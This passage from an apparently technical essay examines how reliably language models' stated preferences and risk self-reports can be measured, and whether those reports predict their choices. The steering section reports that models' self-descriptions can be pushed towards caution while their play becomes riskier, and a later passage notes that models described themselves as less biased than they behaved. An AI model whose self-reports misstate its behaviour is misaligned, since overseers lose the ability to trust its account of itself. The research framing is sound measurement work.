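Comparing options that are close in value can produce the split votes the method needs. Partly for this reason, Mazeika and colleagues favour new pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities. They also found that larger models choose more decisively, which they interpret as a sign of more complete preferences. More decisive choices also leave fewer split votes for estimating how far apart options are in value.

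A model's answers can appear split even when it gives the same answer every time a prompt is repeated. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked option A, whether that was the money or the car. Ten votes in each order add up to a 10 to 10 tie, which the method treats as indifference. But the tie comes entirely from the change in order, so the 20 votes provide about as much information as two observations.

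Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by choosing the same letter every time. In support, they report that counting these pairs of options as ties gave utilities that better predicted the models' other choices. GPT-4o also chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. That is consistent with indifference near $3,000, but a habit of choosing A could also hide a weak preference for either option.

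Changing the dollar amount gives some information about how far apart the options are in value, which repeating the same prompt could not give. It shows that GPT-4o valued the car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, even though the model gave the same answer every time to each prompt. Lottery tasks also vary the amount to find a model's certainty equivalent.

### Reading the answer probabilities

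*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reading the answer probabilities instead of sampling where possible, because doing so eliminates the within-prompt part of the variance. Only $B/m$ then remains in the formula for an average over wordings.

Averaging repeated answers helps more when the answers to the same question vary more. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds. Reading the model's probabilities directly, instead of sampling answers, gives the full two-thirds reduction. In the bungee example with 100 wordings, the standard error would fall only from 0.072 to 0.071, because the answers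 to each wording varied little.

When a model nearly always gives the same answer, the main benefit of computing answer probabilities directly is that they show how concentrated the distribution is. A single computation can distinguish a probability of 98% from one of 99.99%, which thirty identical runs can't do.

A researcher can use the model's probabilities for each rating instead of sampling repeated answers if the service provides them, the reply starts with the rating, and the researcher accounts for other possible replies. For example, if "3" has a probability of 60% and the start of a refusal has 39%, considering only the seven rating digits would make "3" seem nearly certain. The probabilities must also be for the temperature the researcher wants to study.

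The method gives misleading results when the model reasons before it answers. In the earlier example, where 60% of the chains of thought led to "5" and 40% to "2", the probabilities after any one chain imply a variance of 0.09. The actual variance between runs is 2.16, about 24 times as large, because nearly all of it comes from differences between chains.

A researcher could generate many chains and average the final probabilities. This gives a correct estimate, but removes only the 0.09 that arises after the chain. Reducing the other 2.07 still requires repeated runs, so using the probabilities saves almost no work with a reasoning model. Miller therefore recommends the probabilities only when the model answers without a chain of thought, and repeated sampling otherwise.

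### Temperature 0 hides variance

Setting the temperature to 0 also makes the runs agree, apart from small hardware effects. Miller uses the same true-or-false example to argue against doing this unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature.

Let *x* be the model's probability of answering "true" at temperature 1, and suppose that *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Its average is 1/2, and its variance between questions is:

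$$\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dx = \frac{1}{12}$$

Each answer also has a random component. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, the variance of one answer is $x(1-x)$, and the average over all questions is:

$$\int_0^1 x(1-x)\, dx = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The total is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Repeated runs, or the answer probabilities, can remove the 1/6 and leave 1/12.

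At temperature 0, the model answers "true" whenever *x* is above 1/2 and "false" otherwise. Half of the questions now always score 1 and the other half always score 0. The variance within each question is zero, but the variance between questions is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}$$

The total variance is the same as for a single answer at temperature 1, but all of it is now between questions. Repeating the questions can't reduce this variance, so the lowest achievable variance has tripled from 1/12 to 1/4.

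The same happens if *x* varies across wordings of one question. With 100 wordings, reading the probabilities at temperature 1 gives a standard error of 0.029 for the average. At temperature 0, the standard error is 0.05 however many times the researcher repeats each wording, and a change of wording that moved *x* from 0.49 to 0.51 would appear to reverse the model's answer completely.

The effect is small when the answers are concentrated. If *x* is 0.98 for some wordings and 0.02 for others, rounding these to 1 and 0 changes little. This may be why Mazeika and colleagues found that the average utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings.

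## Whether the answer survives a change of wording, order or format

If a model's answer reflects a preference, it should stay the same when the question changes form but not content. If the answer is a habit tied to the exact text of one prompt, it may change. Variation between prompts is therefore a source of error, but also evidence about whether a repeated answer reflects a preference.

Suppose a model rates its likelihood of going bungee jumping at 3 out of 7. If a researcher instead asks how likely it is to turn down the jump, the model should answer 5, the matching position on the reversed scale, if it is reporting a preference. If it has a habit of answering 3, it would answer 3 again. Rewording the question without reversing it is a weaker test, because the model could answer 3 in either case. If the answer changes under such a rewording, the model probably wasn't reporting a preference,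 but if the answer stays the same, the model may just have a habit that covers many wordings.

### Paraphrases and opposite statements

One test in the benchmark by Chidichimo and colleagues pairs yes-or-no questions about values with rewordings. People gave the same answer to a question and its rewording about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so every time.

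The test doesn't show that a model would answer the rewordings alike in separate conversations. Each model received all five questions on a topic in one prompt and answered them in one reply, so it could compare a rewording with the original and repeat its earlier answer. The prompts also didn't describe a respondent, so the requests meant to represent 64 people contained at most 27 different prompts, one for each topic.

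The models did less well on opposite statements from a personality questionnaire. Each model played people with given demographic characteristics and answered one item per request. Chidichimo and colleagues counted a contradiction when the answers to two opposite statements fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint, for example when a model agreed with both. People contradicted themselves on about 8% of pairs. Some models were more consistent than people, with rates as low as 0.5%, but Scout contradicted itself on about 21% of pairs and Qwen3.8-27B on 24%, the highest rate.

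A model could pass the first test and fail the second for several reasons. The simplest is that the rewordings appeared together and the opposite statements appeared separately. Random variation is another, at least for Qwen, which gave matching answers to duplicate items only 54% of the time. A model that picked one of five options at random would contradict itself on 32% of pairs. But randomness is a poor explanation for Scout, which repeated its answers about 93% of the time.

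Scout's contradictions could come from agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Suppose that a model's answer on a seven-point scale is:

$$y = 4 + d\,t + a$$

Here 4 is the midpoint, $t$ is the model's attitude, and $a$ is its agreement bias. The direction $d$ is 1 for a statement that expresses the attitude and −1 for its opposite. If $t$ is 1 and $a$ is 2, the model answers 7 to "I enjoy taking risks" and 5 to "I avoid taking risks", so it agrees with both. Rewording the first statement doesn't change $d$, so the model still answers 7 and a paraphrase test can't detect the bias.

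Averaging the answers to opposite statements, after reversing the second, can also remove the bias. Reversing turns the 5 into a 3, and the average of 7 and 3 is 5, which is the midpoint of 4 plus the attitude of 1. This correction isn't possible with the DOSPERT because all its items are about doing something risky, so a general tendency to give high ratings would look like a taste for risk.

Chidichimo and colleagues don't show that agreement bias caused Scout's contradictions. They also point out that agreeing with opposite statements can be logical, since people behave differently in different situations.

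### Reversing the answer scale

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tried to cancel the effect of the instructions by averaging answers over six versions. They gave 15 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, nine statements from a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Five are about helping others impartially, even when it requires personal sacrifice, and four are about harming some people to help more.

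Each model rated its agreement with each statement on a seven-level scale. There were six versions of the instructions. Two listed the levels in words, in opposite orders. The other four added numbers, with 7 meaning "strongly agree" in two and "strongly disagree" in the other two. The researchers ran each version ten times per statement at temperature 0.5.

Averaging the scores from the two versions of the scale works if the bias is a constant pull towards high numbers. If a model's true position is $x$ and the pull is $b$, it scores $x + b$ when 7 means agreement. When 7 means disagreement, its score is $x - b$ after the researcher reverses it, so the average is $x$. But near either end of the scale, the two errors don't fully cancel, because the model can't answer above 7. With a true position of 6 and a pull of 2, the scores are 7 and 4, and their average is 5.5.

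Reversing the scale also doesn't remove agreement bias, because a model that tends to agree will pick "agree" whichever number stands for it. A model that always picked the first option would average exactly 4 and look neutral. Marraffini and colleagues guarded against such cases by discarding measurements with very high variance. They kept 25 of 30, using a cut-off chosen from a histogram. One of the discarded models, Falcon-40B, had a standard deviation of 2.76 on the statements about helping, close to the maximum of 3.

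The test of whether the instructions mattered used only one model, GPT-3.5, and one statement, with ten runs per version of the instructions at temperature 0. The answers differed between versions by more than chance would predict (p ≈ 0.02). The size of the effect is harder to judge from the test used, Kruskal–Wallis, which compares the ranks of the answers. Its statistic was 14.7 out of a maximum of 59 for 60 answers, so the instructions account for about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The rest is between runs of the same version, which could differ even at temperature 0 because the model reasoned in writing before it answered.

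The best evidence for stable attitudes in this study comes from 90 new statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts checked. Nine models rated them, giving each model one average for statements about helping and one for statements about harm. These 18 averages typically differed from those for the original statements by 0.32 points, and by 0.80 at most. Agreement bias could explain some of this stability, since agreeing with any of the original statements is the utilitarian answer. It can't explain all of it, because models rated the two topics differently. Gemma 1.1 7B, for instance, averaged 6.1 on the original statements about helping and 2.4 on those about harm.

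### Changing the prompt or changing the model

The effect of wording may be small compared with the differences between models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models where a traveller would fly, with 300 American airports to choose from. The models replied with a probability for each destination. The researchers compared these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap at all:

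| Change | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 405B | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 70B to Llama 405B | 0.36 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Regional or hub departure airport | 0.31 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Adding a description of the traveller | 0.13 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. But all the prompt changes in the table alter the content of the question. A student and a retiree may want to fly to different places, so a model's answer should change with the traveller's age.

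The comparisons with the 8B model also contain a lot of random variation. When this model received the same prompt repeatedly, its replies diverged from each other by 0.48 on average, about as much as they diverged from the other models' replies. The 70B and 405B models' replies to a repeated prompt diverged by only 0.17 and 0.15, so the divergence of 0.36 between these two models is better evidence of a real difference, although its margin of error overlaps with those for age and departure airport.

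In a separate check, the researchers changed only the form of the question, using five paraphrases of the prompt and 15 random orders of the airport list. Four summary figures, such as entropy and the probability of the top destination, typically varied by about 10% of their average for both kinds of change. Reordering the list also changed some of the leading destinations. Chicago O'Hare was in the top five in all 15 orders, but Denver was in the top five in only ten.

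Those summary figures can also fail to show a change of preference, since two distributions with the same entropy can favour different airports. The study doesn't report the divergence for the paraphrases, so it doesn't directly compare the effect of changing the wording with the effect of changing the model.

### Option order and indifference

When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked whichever option came first. Each option therefore won in one of the two orders, and Mazeika and colleagues treat this tie as indifference.

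The tie could also come from position bias, a pull towards one place in the list that operates even when the model has a preference. Let $d$ be the strength of the model's preference for $x$ over $y$, and let $s$ be the pull of the first position. The log-odds of choosing $x$ are then:

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = \begin{cases} d + s & \text{if } x \text{ comes first} \\ d - s & \text{if } x \text{ comes second} \end{cases}$$

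An indifferent model with $d = 0$ and $s = 6$ picks the first option 99.8% of the time in either order. A model with $d = 2$ would choose $x$ 88% of the time if position had no effect. With $s = 6$, it picks $x$ 99.97% of the time when $x$ comes first, but only 1.8% of the time when $x$ comes second. In ten runs of each order, it has an 83% chance of picking the first option every time, which would produce a 10 to 10 tie despite its clear preference for $x$.

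If the service provides answer probabilities, two computations can separate the preference from the pull. In this example, the log-odds are 8 and −4. The preference is half their sum, 2, and the pull is half their difference, 6.

A researcher who can't see the probabilities can make one option slightly better and check whether the model switches. If the model uses position only to break ties, a small improvement should make it choose the better option in both orders. If position has a fixed effect, the improvement has to be large enough to outweigh it. For GPT-4o, this means testing many amounts between $1,000 and $10,000, the two amounts at which it made the same choice in both orders. If it picked whichever option came first only between $2,900 and $3,100, it would be close to indifferent at $3,000. If it did so from $2,000 to $5,000, position might be outweighing real differences in value.

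A wide range could also mean that the model has no settled way to compare money with a car. A choice between $3,000 and $3,100 can help tell the two explanations apart, because anyone who wants money should prefer the larger sum. If the model picks whichever sum comes first, position bias is the likely cause. If it picks $3,100 in both orders, the effect of position is worth less than $100 and can't explain ties with the car over a range of $3,000.

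The researcher should also vary the labels separately from the order, by sometimes calling the first option B. Otherwise a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for the first position.

The order of the options affects some models more than others. Chidichimo and colleagues used a question from a US election survey about how much attention people pay to politics, which the survey had asked with the options in both orders. Reversing the order lowered the share of people choosing one of the end options by 4.4 percentage points. When models answered as people with the same demographic characteristics, the share fell by 10.6 points for Mistral Small and moved by half a point or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Scout and Qwen. A change near zero doesn't necessarily mean that order has no effect on a model, because a model that never picks that option would also show no change.

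Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the options, but for risk itself, the main evidence against position bias is still that 14 models always classified themselves the same way.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

A model whose answers stay the same when the wording or order changes may still answer differently when the question asks for a different kind of reply, such as a price instead of a choice. People often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic documented these preference reversals in the 1970s. A preregistered experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview found the same pattern in language models.

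The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer gamble that was more likely to pay out and a riskier one that paid more if it won. For example, a pair could be an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, both worth $8 on average. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles, named a selling price for the safer one, and named a selling price for the riskier one. It did each of these tasks ten times, at both the lowest and the highest reasoning setting.

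A model with a steady attitude to risk should set a higher selling price on whichever gamble it chooses, the safer one if it is risk-averse or the riskier one if it is risk-seeking.

Let $p$ be the share of choices in favour of the safer gamble, and let $q$ be the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counted as half. If we pair choices and prices at random, the probability that they disagree is:

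$$I = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers cases where it chooses the riskier gamble but prices the safer one higher. If a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of runs and prices it higher in 35%, $I$ is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

In the main version of the prompt, average inconsistency was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that chose and priced at random would score 50%, so these totals alone don't rule out noise. The direction of the disagreements does rule it out, because random answers would have produced about as many in each direction. At the lowest settings, 38.9 points came from choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher, and only 9.5 from the reverse. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3.

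The experiment also gives a lower bound on inconsistency, the smallest amount of disagreement that the observed shares allow:

$$I_{\min} = |p - q|$$

When a model always chooses the same gamble and always ranks the prices the same way, $I$ and $I_{\min}$ are equal, so the gap between them reflects how much the answers vary between runs. The gap shrank from 14.2 points at the lowest reasoning settings to 3.6 at the highest, while the lower bound, $I_{\min}$, fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%. More reasoning made the answers more repeatable, but most of the conflict between choosing and pricing remained. The bound is only approximate, since a model answering at random would average an $I_{\min}$ of about 16% with ten samples of each reply.

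Carelessness probably doesn't explain the reversals, because the models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was clearly better than the other. A common explanation for reversals in people is that choosing between gambles draws attention to the probability of winning, while pricing them in dollars draws attention to the size of the payoff. The same may happen in models. They may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original experiments. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

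This result counts against treating either choices or prices as a direct measure of a model's attitude to risk. A model could choose the safer gamble in all ten runs and price the riskier one higher in all ten. Each measurement would look precise, but the two would disagree about which gamble the model prefers. The result doesn't mean that models have no preferences, because people show the same reversals.

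### Free replies, forced choices and longer answers

A smaller study compared two ways of replying to the same kind of question. It asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they would rather do. The twelve tasks included writing a short poem, designing a lethal virus and doing nothing. In one format, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens and could refuse to choose. In the other, it had to select one of the options. The study turned the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

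$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating of task *i*, and doing nothing has a rating of 0. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, which means each model preferred the same tasks to doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings often differed, in some cases by more than the margin of error. This is partly because, when they could reply freely, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disliked. Also, when a model almost always picks the same one of two options, its choices give little information about how far apart the ratings are, so the sizes were always likely to be less stable than the signs.

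Asking for longer answers can even change how a model ranks its values. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five small open models, each with and without tuning. They first had each model choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and inferred from its choices how much it favoured values such as honesty and privacy. They then asked it for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values it cared about most. The ranking from the arguments correlated only weakly with the ranking from the choices, and tuning improved the match only modestly. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since another model, GPT-4o, identified the values in each argument.

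Some apparent changes of format also change the question. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open models divide a sum of money between themselves and another party. Most models offered close to an even split, but they kept more when the researchers presented the decision as a currency exchange. A fair-minded person might do the same, because a currency exchange gives them no obvious reason to share. Switching from the first to the third person also shifted the models' choices. This is closer to a change of wording, although asking what someone else would do isn't quite the same as asking what you would do yourself.

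Answers therefore change least when the options and the type of reply stay the same and only the surrounding words differ. Reordering the options changes some models' answers a lot and others' hardly at all. Changing the type of reply, such as from a choice to a price, causes the largest shifts, which can occur even when answers within each format barely vary. Testing a few paraphrases of the seven-point bungee item would probably underestimate how much the answer depends on how researchers ask. How much it matters for self-rated risk is unknown, because none of these experiments reworded a question about a model's own willingness to take risks.

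## Whether the answer predicts what the model does

A model could give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still behave in ways unrelated to that answer. Psychologists distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

If a researcher measured people's appetite for risk by their head size, the results would be very reliable, because they would barely change from one week to the next and would differ from person to person. But they wouldn't be valid, because head size has nothing to do with appetite for risk. Thirty identical ratings of the bungee item could also be reliable without being valid.

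To check the validity of a risk questionnaire, researchers compare it with something it ought to predict, such as choices between gambles. Noise in either measurement makes the two look less related than they are. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the two reliabilities, the correlation a researcher can expect to see is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

### Self-reports and choices in people

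People's descriptions of themselves also predict their choices poorly. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Switzerland and Germany. A subgroup of 109 took them again six months later, and *Same Person, Different Advice* uses their repeated ratings.

Of the 39 measures, 22 were self-reports, including the DOSPERT. Nine came from tasks such as lotteries and card games, most of which paid real money. The other eight covered how often people did risky things like smoking and gambling, again in their own words. The average correlations were:

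| | Self-reports | Tasks | Risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tasks | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Risky activities | | | 0.18 |

The self-reports agreed with one another only modestly, but Frey and colleagues could still extract a general factor of risk preference from them. People's scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 over six months. The factor also accounted for some of the differences in people's risky activities, but for little or none of the differences in the tasks. Ranking people by their average position across the tasks produced an order that looked almost random.

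Noise explains only part of this. Over six months, the average test-retest correlation was 0.68 for self-reports and 0.46 for tasks. By the formula above, two such measures would correlate at about 0.56 if the underlying relationship were perfect, far above the observed 0.06. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures for unreliability and still found a clear gap. The gap isn't limited to risk. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review that puts the correlation between self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait at roughly 0 to 0.20, in areas that also include self-control and emotional intelligence.

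A model whose risk questionnaire barely predicts its play in a card game is therefore not doing worse than people do.

### Eleven models and four behaviours

The low correlations in humans suggest that a model's self-reports might fail to predict its behaviour either because the questions are too general or because the model lacks a stable disposition that affects both its answers and its choices. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

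The researchers measured four behaviours. For risk-taking, they used the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a loss card deducts many points and ends the round. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree, and answered again. For honesty, it stated its confidence in a factual answer, then stated its confidence again after reviewing the answer. For implicit bias, it took a word-sorting test of stereotypes.

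Each model also filled in two kinds of questionnaire. One was the Big Five inventory, which covers broad traits such as openness and agreeableness. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions about a specific action predict that action much better than their general traits do. It named a policy for the task ahead and measured the model's attitude and intentions towards it, with items along the lines of "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy". Each task had two such policies, which for the card game were avoiding losses and seeking gains. The researchers scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the policy in the questionnaire, and never told the model to be consistent.

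They ran everything twice, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once in separate conversations. The table gives the average correlation within a model for the scale that predicted each behaviour best:

| Behaviour | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
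| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the researchers pooled two scales for each of the first three behaviours, the average correlation between answers and behaviour in the same conversation was 0.40, close to the 0.47 that a large review found between people's intentions and actions. The Big Five traits did not reliably predict behaviour, as only three of their 88 correlations were statistically significant and chance alone would produce about four.

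In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive overall correlation between their stated intentions and how they played. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. For risk-taking, the correlation was weak in both set-ups, and the difference between them was within the margin of error. A correlation of 0.12 means that a model's stated intentions account for 1% to 2% of the variance in how it plays.

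Kocielnik and colleagues then gave each model 30 characters to play, to see whether a richer identity would make its behaviour match its self-reports. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But no additional model showed a positive correlation between self-report and behaviour, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A chatbot given a cautious persona may therefore reliably describe itself as cautious while taking the same risks as before.

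### When the questionnaire is still in the conversation

If a model plays the card game right after answering a questionnaire about seeking gains, the questions and its answers are part of the game's prompt. Its play could then match its answers because it is staying consistent with the earlier text, even if it has no attitude to risk outside that conversation.

The average behaviour of the 11 models supports this explanation:

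| What came before the task | Cards turned over | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| Questionnaire on avoiding losses, or on independent judgement | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questionnaire on seeking gains, or on deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 | 17% |

After questions about seeking gains, models turned over more than twice as many cards as they did without a questionnaire. After questions about independent judgement, they almost never gave in to disagreement. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither cards nor disagreement, changed both behaviours.

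The design doesn't show whether the models followed their own answers or just the wording of the questions, since both stayed in the conversation. Either way, the same-conversation results are a poor guide to deployment, because a developer who asks a model about its attitude to risk will normally use it in other conversations, which don't include the questions or the answers.

### Steering the model from inside

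Separate conversations remove this influence, but a questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts, so a mismatch might come from the prompts rather than from the model. In an October 2026 study, Kocielnik and colleagues dealt with this by using steering, which changes the model internally, and making the same change in both situations.

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a steering direction, researchers typically run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. Adding the result to the activations later, while the model answers something else, pushes it towards whatever distinguished the two sets:

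$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\sigma$ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the dose. A negative dose pushes the activations the opposite way. If a single disposition controlled both what a model says about risk and the risks it takes, changing that disposition should change both.

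The researchers steered four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The models played the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon adds money but a burst loses all of it. They also answered the DOSPERT and the Big Five inventory. The steering directions came from four sources: instructions to take or avoid risk in a task, the model's own earlier choices in the task, descriptions of risk-taking people, and Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers.

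To measure an effect, the researchers took the difference between steering forwards and steering backwards. They expressed it in standard deviations of the same difference for random directions, and counted an effect as real above about 3.5:

| Source of the direction | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 on the DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |
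| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their choices in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices changed choices in all 16 tests, but affected self-descriptions only weakly.

Task instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on choices came from surface cues rather than risk. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" also pushes a model towards large numbers. When the researchers removed such cues from the directions, only 32% of the effect on choices remained, compared with 74% for the own-choice directions.

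They could also combine two directions to push self-reports one way and choices the other. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risk.

The own-choice directions seem to control play in a particular game rather than capture a hidden "true" attitude to risk, because those built from one task kept only 7% of their effect on the other. Frey and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose behaviour in one risk task hardly predicted their behaviour in another. These models may have no general disposition to take risks, in which case a questionnaire could not measure one.

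Steering also creates states that a model might never reach by itself. The experiment shows that self-reports and choices can change independently in small models, but not how much they differ in an ordinary conversation or in a frontier model.

### What identical answers do to these tests

Researchers can't test whether a model's ratings predict its choices by collecting thirty of each in separate conversations and correlating them. The twelfth rating and the twelfth card game are independent random draws, so pairing them is arbitrary, and the correlation will be about zero however well the model's typical rating describes its typical play. If the ratings are all identical, the correlation is undefined. Researchers therefore have to compare different models or create variation within a model themselves.

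Comparing models reveals little about whether their answers predict what they do. With 11 models, a correlation must exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.81. The models may also hardly differ. Kocielnik and colleagues report that attitudes to risk-taking in the card game clustered around 5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

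When the true differences are that small, the effect of a particular wording can swamp them. Suppose the models' real attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the wording of the question shifts each model's rating by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reliability of the ratings is then:

$$R_x = \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.10$$

Even if attitudes correlate with behaviour at 0.8 and the researcher measures behaviour perfectly, the expected correlation between the model's answers and its behaviour is only 0.8 × √0.10, or 0.25. More runs of the same wording won't raise this correlation.

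Psychologists have a similar problem with laboratory tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way. *The reliability paradox* explains that a task can reproduce its effect in many samples and still be poor at telling individuals apart. Frey and colleagues guarded against this by checking that people's answers differed, since a question that everyone answers identically would look perfectly stable on a retest.

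When researchers create variation by changing the settings, the results may not be independent. Kocielnik and colleagues used 54 combinations of three temperatures, three seeds, three system prompts and two policies for each correlation. But temperature and seed don't change the text the model reads, so there were only six different versions of the questionnaires. Margins of error that treat all 54 results as independent are probably too narrow.

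Some of the variation was also noise. When the researchers repeated the same settings in a new conversation, a model's openness scores correlated at only 0.01 with the first set. Scores that unstable can't predict behaviour, which partly explains why the Big Five failed under these settings. Personas raised that correlation to 0.61, which makes them a fairer test, but the Big Five still didn't predict behaviour.

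For the questions about risk, the same comparison gives 0.23 for self-reports and 0.41 for play. The correlation between the two could then be at most √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher, because the questionnaire affected play in one of the two conversations. The correlation of 0.12 in separate conversations is still weak, but less so relative to a maximum of 0.31 than to a maximum of 1.

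For every behaviour except risk-taking, the results formed two separate clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mostly reflects a single difference between two groups. The correlation can be strong even if a model's behaviour never changes. For example, a model might rate its intention to avoid bias at 7 and its intention to follow its first reaction at 2, then show the same strong bias every time. Its behaviour fits the second policy better than the first, so the correlation between intention and fit is −1.

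This probably explains much of the −0.59 for implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues take it to mean that stronger intentions to avoid bias go with more bias, as sometimes happens in people. But when they compared changes in intention with changes in the bias score itself, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. The models described themselves as less biased than they were, but the data don't show that stronger intentions made them more biased.

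Reading answer probabilities, as the steering study did, avoids part of the problem. If steering lowers the probability of a rating from 99.9% to 99%, thirty sampled answers will probably be the same before and after, but the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. However, a large change in log-odds may never change an answer that a user would see.

### Whether better questions would predict more

One defence of self-reports is that narrow questions predict behaviour better than broad questionnaires. The contrast between specific intentions and Big Five traits supports this, although the specific questions had an advantage because they named the policy the researchers used to score the behaviour. Narrow questions still aren't sufficient. Contreras wrote his items specifically for chat models, and the answers correlated at only .09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour.

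The defenders' best evidence is on honesty, where the average correlation was still 0.53 in separate conversations. But the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.15 or below for seven of the other eight models. Self-reports may therefore be useful for some models and behaviours, but a researcher would have to measure the behaviour first to find out which.

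Letting models decline to answer can also make their stated preferences better predict their choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract comparisons and in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and the researchers ignored those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

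The researchers sampled deterministically, so a model would make the same forced choice on every run. But when the models had a neutral option in the abstract comparisons, they took it at least 48% of the time. Many of the forced answers were therefore repeatable choices between values that the models would not have ranked if they had been offered a neutral option.

The improvement depended on leaving neutral options out of the dilemmas. When Mahajan and colleagues included them, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to produce a stable ranking. The study also concerns moral values rather than risk.

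Card games may also be the wrong test. In the data from Frey and colleagues, people's self-reports were more closely related to risky activities in their lives (0.13) than laboratory tasks were (0.03). That may be partly because people also reported the activities themselves. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer risk questions by recalling things they have done, but a chat model can't do this in a new conversation.

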